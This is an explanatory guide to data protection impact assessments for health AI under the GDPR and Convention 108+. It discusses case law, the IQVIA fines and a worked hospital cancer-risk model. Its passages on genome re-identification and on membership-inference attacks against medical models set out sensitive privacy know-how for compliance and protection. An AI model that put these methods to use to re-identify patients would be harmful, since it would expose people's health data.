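# Data protection impact assessments for health AI under the GDPR and Convention 108+

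## The assessment and the two legal instruments that call for it

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a written assessment, made before an organisation processes personal data, of how the processing could harm people and how the organisation will prevent that harm. Article 35 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires one when the processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. European regulators use nine criteria to screen for high risk. Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised data protection treaty, obliges the states that join it to impose a similar duty.

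The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is the EU body through which the national regulators issue joint guidance. According to its *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), a DPIA describes how an organisation will process data, assesses whether the processing is necessary and appropriate, and identifies and reduces the risks to individuals. The announcement came with a template, which the EDPB adopted on 14 April 2026 and put out for public consultation until 9 June. The template is optional, and organisations can choose their own method of analysing risk. However, the national regulators intend to adopt it, either as their only template or as a model that their own templates will follow.

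The assessment considers risks to the patient, which are not the same as risks to the hospital. If a genetic test leaked, the hospital might face a modest fine and some embarrassment, while the patient might lose a job. The assessment has to come first because a project is easier to change while it is still a plan, and much of the harm may be irreversible once the records have been shared. The Council of Europe's *Right to Privacy and Data Protection*, a guide to human rights in health AI among other fields, cites a British case from 2017 in which a healthcare institution gave a private company more than a million patient files to test an AI system still in development. The files were pseudonymised, meaning that nobody could tie them to a patient without additional information kept separately, but the UK's Information Commissioner still found a breach of data protection law and of the right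 to privacy.

The DPIA grew out of the privacy impact assessment, which government agencies in Canada, New Zealand and Australia adopted in the 1990s and the UK's Information Commissioner promoted with a handbook in 2007. EU law at the time, under the 1995 Data Protection Directive, required organisations to notify the regulator of their processing. This created a lot of paperwork and, as the EU legislature acknowledged in recital 89 of the GDPR, did not always improve protection. The GDPR dropped general notification. Instead, Article 35, which has applied since 25 May 2018, requires organisations to assess their riskier processing themselves.

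### The people involved and the kinds of data

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, called the data subject. The controller is the person or body that decides why and how to process the data, and is responsible for carrying out any DPIA. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf, as a cloud host does for a hospital. The supervisory authority is the independent national regulator for data protection. Article 2 of the Council of Europe's *Convention 108 Plus* (2018), the consolidated text of the modernised treaty, uses nearly the same vocabulary but identifies the controller by its "decision-making power with respect to data processing".

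Article 9 GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data, including health and genetic data, unless one of ten exceptions applies. The best-known exception is explicit consent. Others cover medical care by professionals under a duty of secrecy, and scientific research that has a basis in EU or national law. Member states may add their own conditions for genetic, biometric and health data, so a genomic project that is lawful in one EU country may have to meet further conditions in another.

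Article 4(13) GDPR defines genetic data as personal data about a person's inherited or acquired genetic characteristics that give unique information about that person's physiology or health. Such data typically come from analysing a biological sample. Because the definition includes acquired characteristics, it covers mutations that arise in a tumour during life as well as variants a patient was born with. "Genomic data" here means genetic data covering much or all of a genome.

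Article 4(15) of the GDPR defines health data as personal data related to a person's physical or mental health, including the provision of health care, which reveal information about that person's health status. Recitals are part of the preamble and create no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 35 covers past, current and future health, and it lists disease risk alongside diagnoses and treatment, whatever the source of the information. A record of an appointment at a cancer genetics clinic is therefore health data even if the file contains no result.

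Article 6 of Convention 108+ divides the categories a little differently. It covers genetic data as such, but covers other personal data "for the information they reveal" about health. Whether data count as health data therefore depends on what someone can learn from them, not on a label such as "administrative record".

### Inferred health data: the *Lindenapotheke* judgment

An AI system's inferences can be uncertain or wrong, which raises the question of how certain a conclusion about someone's health must be before the GDPR treats the underlying data as health data. The leading answer comes from a dispute between two German pharmacists. The owner of the Lindenapotheke pharmacy had been selling pharmacy-only medicines on Amazon since 2017. Customers entered their name, delivery address and product details. A competitor sued under German unfair competition law, arguing that these orders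 contained health data and that the seller had no explicit consent to process them. Two lower courts agreed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether such orders are health data when the medicine needs no prescription.

There was a reasonable argument for excluding the orders from the category, since people sometimes buy painkillers for a spouse or to keep at home. Fratini (2024) recounts that Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the Court, proposed excluding them insofar as they allow only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions about the health of the person ordering.

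The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), delivered on 4 October 2024, did not follow that advice and held that the orders are health data. The Court reasoned that an order links a person to a medicine and to its therapeutic indications and uses. That link allows a conclusion about health status by "comparison or deduction", which is enough to make the order health data. This holds even if the medicine is only probably meant for the customer, or is in fact for somebody else. In the Court's view, distinguishing between types of medicine, or between prescription and non-prescription sales, would defeat the GDPR's aim of a high level of protection. Germany's Bundesgerichtshof applied the ruling in *Arzneimittelbestelldaten II* (2025) of 27 March 2025 and treated the Amazon orders as health data.

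It is less clear how far the ruling reaches. The Court set no minimum probability for the inference, and a determined analyst can guess at someone's health from a grocery bill. A medicine has a stated medical use, which most groceries lack, so one could argue that the ruling does not extend to grocery purchases. The developer of a medical prediction model would struggle to argue that the inference is too remote, because the model exists to make it. Ordinary-looking inputs, such as a postcode or a record of missed appointments, may also count as health data once a model uses them to estimate illness.

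The pharmacist in the judgment had to ask for explicit consent, but a hospital may be able to rely on another of the exceptions in Article 9 instead.

### The GDPR: who made it, whom it binds, who enforces it

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted the GDPR, formally Regulation (EU) 2016/679, on 27 April 2016. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state without a national statute, and it binds companies, public bodies and individuals. It also applies in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway through the European Economic Area. It covers a controller or processor based elsewhere, such as a software firm in Boston, when that organisation offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there.

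Enforcement lies first with the supervisory authorities, which can investigate, order changes, ban processing and impose fines. The maximum fine for failing to carry out a required DPIA is 10 million euros or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaching Article 9, it is 20 million euros or 4 per cent. Each member state decides whether, and how far, its authority may fine public bodies, including public hospitals.

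Patients can complain to the authority, go to court and claim compensation. In *Lindenapotheke*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that national law may also let competitors sue over a GDPR infringement as an unfair commercial practice. The Court welcomed such suits because they could prevent many infringements. Where national law allows them, a supplier of medical AI may face lawsuits from competitors as well as action by the authority over data protection failings.

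### Convention 108 and Convention 108+

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, and its court is the European Court of Human Rights. It opened Convention 108 for signature in 1981. Countries outside Europe can join, and some have, including Argentina, Mauritius and Uruguay. In May 2018, the Committee of Ministers met at Elsinore and adopted an amending protocol (CETS No. 223). "Convention 108+" refers to the treaty as the protocol would amend it. The Council of Europe presents the protocol as a response to information technologies developed since 1981, and as a bridge between regions and legal systems, including the EU's new rules.

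Convention 108+ binds states, not hospitals, and a state can breach it by failing to put its rules into national law. Article 10 requires that law to include a duty to examine the likely impact of processing before it starts. Day-to-day enforcement is also national. Article 12 requires states to provide sanctions and remedies, and Article 15 requires them to set up independent supervisory authorities that can investigate, issue decisions and go to court. A Convention Committee will sit above these authorities and, under Article 4, may evaluate how effective each state's measures are. It will have no power to impose fines like the GDPR's, and it will come into being only after the modernised treaty enters into force.

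The protocol has not yet entered into force. It needs 38 ratifications and will then bind only the states that have ratified it. Moldova's ratification on 15 May 2026 was the 34th, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). The treaty's consultative committee confirmed that total at its June meeting, when there were 46 signatures, as the Council of Europe's *Rapport abrégé* (2026) records. The monthly lists in the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) show no new ratification of the protocol for the rest of June, or for September, October or November, so on these records it is still four ratifications short.

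The four missing ratifications could come from inside the EU. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals*, a government table of signatures and ratifications, lists twelve states that have signed without ratifying. Seven are EU members: Belgium, the Czech Republic, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. The other five are Cabo Verde, Norway, Russia (whose signature has counted as suspended since March 2022), Tunisia and the United Kingdom. Denmark is the only EU member that has not signed. The seven EU signatories are already subject to the GDPR, so a lack of data protection law is hardly the obstacle. The Council of Europe's *65th meeting of the Bureau of the Committee of Convention 108 (T-PD)* (2026) records that the committee's bureau reviewed the state of ratifications in March 2026 and welcomed a commitment from the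 European Commission to support EU member states in their efforts to ratify.

Until the protocol enters into force, several other rules bind these states.

- The 1981 Convention continues to bind its parties. It already treats health data as sensitive and allows their automatic processing only where national law provides appropriate safeguards, but it has no separate category for genetic data and no duty to assess impact in advance.
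- National law applies in full, and in the EU that includes the GDPR. Article 4 of Convention 108+ also requires a state to have its implementing measures in force by the time it ratifies. On paper, then, the 34 ratifying states should already have an impact duty in their own law.
- Five states have declared that they will apply the protocol provisionally: Bulgaria, Cyprus, Estonia, Lithuania and Norway. Norway has done so without ratifying, with effect from 1 February 2019. Provisional application works only between states that have made the same declaration, so it helps little in dealings with anyone else.
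- For the Council of Europe's own members there is also Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private life. The Council of Europe points to *Z v. Finland* (1997) for the principle that national law must contain safeguards against the unauthorised sharing of health data. A patient who has exhausted the national courts can take the state to Strasbourg over it.

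### The invented example

A hospital group has three hospitals in one EU member state that has ratified the protocol. The group and a software supplier train a model that predicts a patient's risk of hereditary cancer. Some people inherit gene variants that make certain cancers much more likely. Variants in the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes, for example, raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The group wants to find these people sooner so that doctors can offer them earlier or more frequent scans.

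The training data are the records of 60,000 patients, including whole genomes for 12,000 of them. The hospitals will use the model on 25,000 new patients a year to decide who is offered closer screening, so by the end of the third year it will have scored more people than are in the training data.

All of these patients are data subjects. The 60,000 contribute their records to a tool that may never be used on them. The 25,000 a year are affected by its results, and a patient whom the model wrongly scores as low-risk may miss a scan that would have caught a tumour early. Using these patients' data may also affect their parents, siblings and children, who share about half their DNA with the patient and may never have visited any of the three hospitals.

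The medical records are health data and the genomes are genetic data on any reading. The scores are also health data. Recital 35 expressly includes disease risk, and after *Lindenapotheke* the group could not argue that a score falls outside the category because it is only a probability. This applies to scores showing low risk as well as high risk, so each year of use creates 25,000 new items of health data that no doctor has recorded and no patient has supplied.

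For now, the hospitals' duty to carry out a DPIA comes from the GDPR. Convention 108+ will bind their state once four more countries ratify it, which could easily happen while the model is still in use.

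## Establish whether the data and the model count as personal data

The GDPR applies only to personal data, so an organisation that works with truly anonymous data needs no DPIA. If it wrongly treats personal data as anonymous and skips a required DPIA, it breaches Article 35 as soon as processing starts, because the assessment must come first. In September 2026 Italy's supervisory authority fined IQVIA, a company that analyses health data for drug makers and researchers, 7 million euros over a patient database it had called anonymous. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), the authority found, among other things, that IQVIA had carried out no DPIA.

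In a health AI project, the training records, the trained model, and the model's inputs and outputs may each count as personal data. The inputs and outputs are usually easy to classify once doctors use the model, because a doctor has to know which patient a score belongs to. The model is harder to classify because its weights may reveal information about patients, even though nobody can read a patient's file directly from them. Even if the model is anonymous, a DPIA is still needed if the developer trained it on personal data. Removing identifiers from patient records also counts as processing personal data.

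### The test in recital 26

Under recital 26 of the GDPR, a person is identifiable if the controller or anyone else could identify them, directly or indirectly, by "means reasonably likely to be used". A hospital therefore has to consider whether people outside it, as well as its own staff, could identify someone from the data. Anyone applying the test must also consider the cost of identification, the time it would take, the technology available now and how that technology is developing.

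Recital 26 of the GDPR gives "singling out" as an example of a means of identifying someone. Singling out means isolating one person's records from everyone else's, which is possible without knowing the person's name. The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, used the idea in a practical test in its *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques*. The test asks whether anyone could still single out a person in the data, link separate records about the same person, or infer facts about that person with significant probability. Regulators still use this test.

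Data can fall outside the definition of personal data even if some risk of identification remains. In *Breyer* (2016), a case about whether a website's logs of visitors' IP addresses were personal data, the Court of Justice held that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is in reality insignificant. The Court did not quantify "insignificant", so competent assessors can disagree about the same dataset.

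Pseudonymisation usually does not meet this standard. A hospital that keeps the list linking codes to patients still holds personal data, because it can re-identify the patients. Destroying the list may not be enough, because a record with a year of birth, sex, clinic and four appointment dates may match only one person in a town.

### Pseudonymised data in different hands: *EDPS v SRB*

It is less obvious whether coded records are personal data for a software firm that receives them from a hospital but never sees the list linking the codes to patients. The leading case comes from banking. After Banco Popular Español failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the auditing firm Deloitte without having told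 the commenters that it would. Several of them complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator for the EU's institutions, which found that the SRB had breached its duty to inform them. The EU's General Court annulled that decision, and the EDPS appealed.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (4 September 2025) set aside the General Court's ruling but agreed that pseudonymised data are not personal data in all cases and for every person. Pseudonymisation may effectively prevent people other than the controller from identifying the data subject, in which case the data are not personal data for them. The duty to inform, however, belongs to the relationship between the controller and the data subject, so identifiability is assessed at the time of collection and from the controller's point of view. The SRB therefore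 had to tell people about Deloitte whether or not the comments were personal data in Deloitte's hands. The judgment interprets the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same words as the GDPR.

This changes little for a hospital, which can identify its patients and so must tell them who will receive their data, even if the recipient cannot identify anyone. The Court did not rule on DPIAs, but the duty to carry one out probably works the same way, since it also falls on the controller and arises before any transfer.

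The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes in *French Supreme Court rules on pseudonymisation vs anonymisation* (2026) that properly pseudonymised records may fall outside the GDPR for a company that receives them from another organisation to train AI and lacks the means to identify anyone. It adds that the company would need strong evidence of this. The definition of personal data looks fairly stable, since a compromise text described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) would leave it unchanged and move the "means reasonably likely" test from the recital into a new article.

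### IQVIA in France: the company that designed the pseudonymisation

IQVIA's French subsidiary relied on the SRB judgment within weeks of its publication, but lost. On 26 May 2026, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined it 5 million euros over two databases covering tens of millions of people. According to the CNIL's *Health data* (2026), the authority had authorised one database in 2018 and the other in 2021, on conditions meant to protect patients. Its inspections followed an investigation by the television programme *Cash Investigation*.

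The larger database, LRX, takes its data from pharmacies, in a process that PPC Land (2026) describes from the text of the decision. When a pharmacist records a sale, a module in the pharmacy's software extracts the patient's year of birth and sex, the prescription details, and a code made by hashing the patient's national health identifier. Hashing turns an input into a fixed string and is meant to be hard to reverse. An intermediary hashes the code again, a second intermediary transforms it once more, and the record enters the database. IQVIA advertised that it could follow 20 million patients over time. The other database, EMR, holds data from doctors on diagnoses, symptoms, allergies, weight, vaccinations, sick leave, marital status and number of children.

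IQVIA applied for its authorisations on the basis that the data were personal, and confirmed this to inspectors in 2021. In October 2025, with a hearing already scheduled, it filed a new argument that the records were anonymous in its hands because it could re-identify patients only by impractical or unlawful means. It added that it did not intend to try and that its contracts prohibited it from doing so.

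The CNIL rejected the comparison with Deloitte because Deloitte had only received comments, whereas IQVIA had set the specifications for the extraction module and organised the whole chain of intermediaries. Stephenson Harwood's *Anonymisation through the eyes of the French Data Protection Authority* (2026) reports that the CNIL treated everything from the pharmacy counter to the database as one processing operation, with IQVIA as its controller. IQVIA was therefore responsible for the data from a stage when the patients were plainly identifiable.

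The CNIL also had evidence that identification was possible. Its rapporteur, the official who prepares the case against the company, searched open Facebook groups for people with rare diseases. In a group for spinal muscular atrophy, patients had posted their names, treatment dates, prescriptions and places of care. These details were enough to isolate one patient in LRX within minutes, with an ordinary internet connection. The permanent patient code made this much easier, because finding one of a patient's prescriptions led to all the others. LRX also recorded location by clusters of only nine pharmacies.

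The CNIL considered what IQVIA or someone else could do with the data, and treated the company's intentions as irrelevant. A contractual ban on re-identification did not help either, because *Breyer* refers to means prohibited by law, not by contract. A "no re-identification" clause between a hospital and its supplier therefore reduces the risk, but on this view the data are still personal.

The CNIL's reasoning is open to criticism on two points. It held that if reasonable means can identify a single person, the whole dataset is personal data. Taken literally, this would make any large collection of individual health records very hard to anonymise, since some patients will always have a rare disease and a public profile. Stephenson Harwood also objects that the CNIL showed what someone could do without assessing how likely anyone was to do it, although recital 26 refers to means "reasonably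 likely" to be used. The UK regulator asks what a motivated intruder would try. I doubt that considering likelihood would have changed the outcome.

 A search that takes a few minutes and costs nothing would be a likely means on almost any reading.

France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, had already accepted similar reasoning. HSF Kramer reports that on 13 February 2026 the court upheld fines totalling 1.8 million euros against three companies in the Cegedim group, which ran comparable databases. It found the risk of re-identification "not insignificant", given the patient code, the exact consultation dates and the identifiers of the health professionals.

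The other breaches depended on the data being personal. None of the four pharmacies that inspectors checked had told its customers about IQVIA. The module extracted data even in the roughly 4,000 pharmacies that had declined to take part, and an intermediary had to filter their data out. Users could open the EMR database with only a username and password, although the authorisation required a second factor. The breaches did not include a missing DPIA. The CNIL gave IQVIA six months to correct the outstanding breaches, with a penalty of 10,000 euros for each day of delay after that.

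### IQVIA in Italy: the missing assessment

The Italian decision, dated 23 September 2026, concerned the records of about one million patients of 800 family doctors. *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the doctors all used the same practice software, and that IQVIA commissioned an add-on that extracted and transmitted the records. In return, IQVIA paid the vendor for the doctors' software subscriptions. Every six months, one copy of the data went to a scientific society of family doctors. IQVIA converted another copy into its own format, applied further privacy measures and used it for studies requested by pharmaceutical companies, which received the results as aggregated reports.

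IQVIA argued that the data were anonymous because names had been removed and clients saw only totals. The authority, known as the Garante, examined the database itself. Each patient kept the same code for years, alongside a year of birth, sex, diagnoses, symptoms, prescriptions, examinations, vaccinations and location data, which made it possible to single patients out and re-identify them by reasonable means. The database also contained directly identifying information on about 3,370 patients, with health data for some 3,080 of them. Sky TG24's *Iqvia, 7 mln di multa dal Garante per la gestione dei dati* (2026) quotes the Garante's list of this identifying information, which includes names, tax codes, addresses and contact details.

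The Garante held that IQVIA had been the controller since the data left the doctors' computers, because it had paid for the extraction software and written the instructions for it. It also found failings of the kind a DPIA would have examined. IQVIA had no appropriate legal basis, had not adequately informed patients, had set no retention periods for data going back to 2001, and had inadequate security. It had not carried out a DPIA. The Garante imposed one fine for all these violations, with no separate amount for the missing DPIA. In setting the fine, it considered that the doctors had stopped sending data in 2023 and that IQVIA had cooperated.

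IQVIA had some warning, because in June 2023 the Garante had ruled against THIN, another company that collected doctors' records and called them anonymous. Mondaq's *Did I really anonymize that data* describes THIN's method as robust. It replaced the patient's ID with a random code and added a hash. The fine was only 15,000 euros. IQVIA's database received no new data after the THIN decision and a Milan court judgment of May 2024, but the company kept using it for studies.

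If IQVIA wants to continue, it has 120 days to find a legal basis, inform patients, carry out a DPIA and appoint the doctors as its processors. Alternatively, the doctors can anonymise the data themselves, with safeguards the Garante specifies, before any of it reaches IQVIA. IQVIA has reserved the right to appeal, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026).

### Identifying people from their genomes

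Genomes are harder to anonymise than the prescriptions and diagnoses that the IQVIA databases held, because a genome is practically unique to one person, hardly changes over a lifetime and overlaps with those of relatives.

Homer and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that even pooled genetic data can reveal who is in the pool. They took positions in the genome where people commonly differ and compared a known person's DNA with the pool and with a reference population. For each position *j* they calculated

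D(j) = |Y(j) − Pop(j)| − |Y(j) − M(j)|

where Y is the frequency of a variant in the person, Pop its frequency in the reference population and M its frequency in the mixture. A positive value means that the person resembles the mixture more than the population. One position tells an attacker almost nothing, but the small differences add up over hundreds of thousands of positions. The method detected people who had contributed less than 0.1 per cent of the DNA in a mixture. The same arithmetic works on the summary tables that genetic studies used to publish freely, and the US National Institutes of Health withdrew such tables from open access that year.

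The attacker in Homer's study already has the person's DNA and learns only whether that person took part. In *Identifying Personal Genomes by Surname Inference*, Gymrek and colleagues (2013) instead started with an unnamed genome and looked for the person's name. Men usually inherit both their surname and their Y chromosome from their father, so the researchers searched public genealogy databases for matching Y-chromosome markers. They estimated that this would recover the surname of about 12 per cent of white American men. Adding an age and a US state typically narrowed the search to about a dozen men. The researchers traced nearly 50 participants in a research collection using public records and family trees.

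A hospital that removes the names from whole genomes should assume that the genomes remain personal data, because a patient may be identifiable through a distant relative's DNA. In *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* (2018), Erlich and colleagues analysed data on 1.28 million people in a consumer DNA database. About 60 per cent of searches for a person of European descent found a third cousin or closer relative, from whom a genealogist can work towards the person. Erlich and colleagues also calculated that a database covering 2 per cent of a population would provide such a match for nearly everyone in that population. These figures depend on who has joined the databases, and a patient in a European region with few members could be harder to find. A genealogy website's terms of use may forbid this kind of search, but the CNIL did not accept contractual bans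 as sufficient.

### When a trained model holds personal data

The main guidance on models is the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. The EDPB concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and should be assessed case by case. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from it, or obtain such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment must cover all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use. A model designed to provide information about the people whose data it was trained on cannot count as anonymous.

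Who can access a model affects whether it counts as personal data. Anyone can attack a model file published on the internet, with any tool and no time limit, while a model behind a hospital login is open to fewer people, who can send it fewer queries. The EDPB expects developers to keep evidence of how they selected and reduced the training data, and of how well the model resisted known attacks. If the documents do not show that anonymisation was effective, the supervisory authority may conclude that the controller has not met its duty to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB has since drafted general guidelines on anonymisation, which were still in consultation when Stephenson Harwood discussed them in July 2026. The draft treats an attacker's motivation as subjective and liable to change, as the CNIL did.

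Some models contain personal data by design. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, classifies a new patient by finding the most similar old ones, so it stores the old patients' records. Most other models store only weights, and the developer has to test whether these leak training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to work out whether a given record was in the training set, often by checking whether the model's prediction for it has unusually high confidence. Memorisation is a broader problem, in which the model can reproduce parts of its training data.

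Recent research finds both in medical models, to varying degrees.

- Nemecek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, attacked Llemr, a model that answers questions about patient records. They used the model's error on each record as a signal, and also tried paraphrased questions. The leakage was limited but measurable.
- Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, examined models adapted to medical text, including some trained on more than 13,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. They found memorisation in every setting they tried, and more of it than earlier work had reported for general-purpose models.
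- Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested a model trained on coded hospital records. They tried to separate real leaks from good guesses, since a model that predicts insulin for a diabetic has not necessarily memorised anyone. The risk grew with how much the attacker already knew about the patient.
- In *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026), Nemecek and colleagues planted artificial sequences in the training data of several DNA models and then tried to recover them. The models did memorise, to a degree that depended on their design and on how they were trained.

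These experiments mostly concern models that generate text or sequences. A model that returns a single risk score gives an attacker less information, so the results do not apply directly to the hospital group's model. They still make it hard for a developer to justify calling a model anonymous without testing it.

### The hospital group's model

Suppose that the group's three hospitals serve a region of 1.2 million people and that all 12,000 patients whose genomes are in the training data live there. A resident picked at random has a 1 per cent chance of being one of those patients. Now suppose that an attacker has a membership test that flags 10 per cent of the people who are in the training data (the true positive rate) and 0.1 per cent of those who are not (the false positive rate).

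| | In the training genomes | Not in them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 1,188 | 2,388 |
| Not flagged | 10,800 | 1,186,812 | 1,197,612 |
| Total | 12,000 | 1,188,000 | 1,200,000 |

Of the 2,388 people the test flags, 1,200 are in the training data. The test misses nine members out of ten, but a flag still raises the probability that a person is in the training data from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. For someone the test does not flag, the probability falls only to 0.9 per cent.

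The probability depends mainly on the false positive rate. At 1 per cent instead of 0.1, the test would flag 11,880 outsiders and the probability would reach only 9 per cent. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends reporting how many members an attack finds at a very low false positive rate. Average accuracy can hide an attack that is useless on most people but reliable on a few. The probability also depends on what the attacker already knows. For someone who knows that a patient is among the 60,000 training records, it starts at 20 per cent, and a positive result raises it to 96.

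An attacker would need the person's genome, which limits who could carry out the attack. But a consumer DNA company or another hospital may have the genome without knowing that the person was a patient here, and that fact is itself health data. The model could therefore add to what an attacker knows, even if, as the group could fairly argue, the genome already reveals far more. A 50 per cent chance is also hard to call insignificant, although no court has set a figure.

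To find out how its real model behaves, the group could train a test copy on 6,000 of the genomes and keep the other 6,000 out of training for comparison. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it should expect about six false alarms, too few to measure the rate precisely, so it would be better to obtain more genomes that were not used in training. If the leakage is high, the group can retrain with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one patient's record, and test again.

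If the supplier only receives coded records and has no realistic way to identify anyone, it can try to argue that the records are not personal data in its hands. The SRB judgment left that argument open, though whole genomes make it difficult. If the supplier also specifies which fields the hospitals' software extracts and how the codes work, its position is closer to IQVIA's than to Deloitte's.

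Given these numbers, the group should treat the model as personal data, along with the training records, the genomes and the scores. The supplier would then need a legal basis to pass the model to other hospitals, and patients could try to exercise their rights over it. But the group would gain little by arguing that the model is not personal data, because it processes personal data anyway when it trains the model and each time it scores one of the 25,000 new patients a year.

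## Decide whether an assessment is required

The hospital group must carry out a DPIA because its model is trained on the records of 60,000 patients, and Article 35(3) GDPR requires an assessment for large-scale processing of health data. Many smaller projects are harder to classify, so it helps to apply the tests in order. A controller first checks the three cases in Article 35(3), then the lists its supervisory authority publishes, and then the general high-risk test in Article 35(1). One match is enough to require a DPIA unless an exemption applies. If Article 35(3) and the lists produce no match, the controller must still apply the general test, because neither is exhaustive.

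### The three cases in Article 35(3)

Article 35(3)(b) requires an assessment for large-scale processing of special categories of data or of data about criminal convictions. Most hospital AI falls under it, whatever the software does. Even a model that only predicts which patients will miss an appointment needs an assessment if it processes enough patient records.

Article 35(3)(a) of the GDPR requires an assessment when a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people is used to make decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes evaluating a person's health. The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines on automated decisions give decisions that affect access to health services as an example of those with similarly significant effects. A score that helps determine whom doctors invite for closer cancer screening probably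 meets both conditions.

Article 35(3)(a) can require an assessment even when a doctor makes the final decision. Hospitals often cite the doctor's role as a reason they are exempt, but that role is relevant to Article 22, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Article 35(3)(a) does not contain that word. The hospitals' argument is also weaker under Article 22 since the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, in which the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital whose doctors almost always follow the model.

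Article 35(3)(c) covers large-scale, systematic monitoring of publicly accessible areas. It rarely matters for medical AI, though it could apply to a hospital that uses cameras and software to detect falls in its entrance halls.

### What counts as large scale

The GDPR does not define "large scale", but Recital 91 describes large-scale operations as those that handle a considerable amount of personal data at regional, national or supranational level and could affect many people. Under the recital, an individual physician or other health professional who processes patients' data is not doing so on a large scale, and a DPIA "should not be mandatory". The recital does not make clear whether a practice of six doctors or a private clinic with 8,000 patients processes data on a large scale.

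For such cases, the Article 29 Working Party listed four factors in its 2017 guidelines on DPIAs, known as WP248 rev.01, which the EDPB endorsed in May 2018:

- the number of people concerned, either as a figure or as a share of the relevant population
- the volume of data or the range of different items
- how long the processing lasts
- the geographical area it covers

The guidelines do not say how to weigh these factors. A research team with 3,000 whole genomes has data on fairly few people, but it has a great deal about each of them and may keep it for decades. That team would be safer treating its work as large-scale.

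Some national authorities have published numerical thresholds for large-scale processing. Estonia's authority sets the threshold at 5,000 people for special categories of data, 10,000 for certain other risky data, such as financial or location records, and 50,000 for everything else. The Dutch authority always regards a hospital's processing as large-scale. For a general practice, it looks at whether the practice keeps patient files in one system and either has more than 10,000 registered patients or treats more than 10,000 a year on average. A practice with 7,000 patients would therefore exceed the Estonian threshold but not the Dutch one.

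The hospital group exceeds these figures several times over. Its 60,000 training records are twelve times the Estonian threshold, and the 12,000 genomes and the 25,000 new patients a year would each be enough alone. The hospitals serve a region of 1.2 million people. If all the patients in the training data live there, the records cover one resident in twenty.

Thresholds like these reduce disputes, but they measure only one of the four factors. A clinic with 4,900 patients may still need an assessment, especially if it holds genetic data.

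### The national lists

Article 35(4) obliges each supervisory authority to publish a list of processing that requires a DPIA. Article 35(5) allows it to also list processing that does not. The EDPB reviewed most of the draft lists in 2018 to make them more consistent. It concluded that processing genetic data does not by itself make a high risk likely, but that the lists should require a DPIA when at least one other risk criterion is present.

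Four of the lists show how much variety remained after that review.

| List | Health data | Genetic data | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Health data that hospitals and social care institutions process to care for people | Genetic data of vulnerable people, including patients | Not named |
| Germany (private sector) | Extensive processing of data under professional secrecy | If at least one other WP248 criterion applies | AI that steers interaction with people or evaluates personal aspects of them |
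| Italy | Regular processing of data about vulnerable people, including patients | Systematic processing | An example of innovative technology, if at least one other WP248 criterion applies |
| Spain | Special categories in general | Use for any purpose | Not named, but the list covers new technologies |

In France, a controller needs a DPIA if the processing matches one entry on the French list. Spain's authority expects a DPIA in most cases where the processing matches two or more entries on its own list. A Spanish laboratory that uses genetic data therefore has to look for a second match, which it will usually find because genetic data also fall under the entry for special categories of data.

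*High Risk Categorisations in GDPR vs AI Act*, a manuscript by Rintamäki, Golpayegani and colleagues, is the most extensive comparison. It covers the lists of all 27 EU member states and the three other European Economic Area countries. The researchers broke the lists down into about a hundred activities and recorded which countries named each one. Genetic data appeared in about two dozen lists, and scoring or evaluating people in about twenty. Only three lists included extensive use of sensitive data to develop algorithms, which is what the hospital group does when it trains its model. According to the manuscript, five countries named the use of AI: Austria, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany and Greece.

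That last count looks too low, because Italy's list expressly mentions artificial intelligence systems among its innovative technologies. The comparison used machine translation for lists not available in English, which makes such differences easy to miss. The manuscript also gives three different totals for the number of activities (94, 100 and 106), so its figures are only a rough guide.

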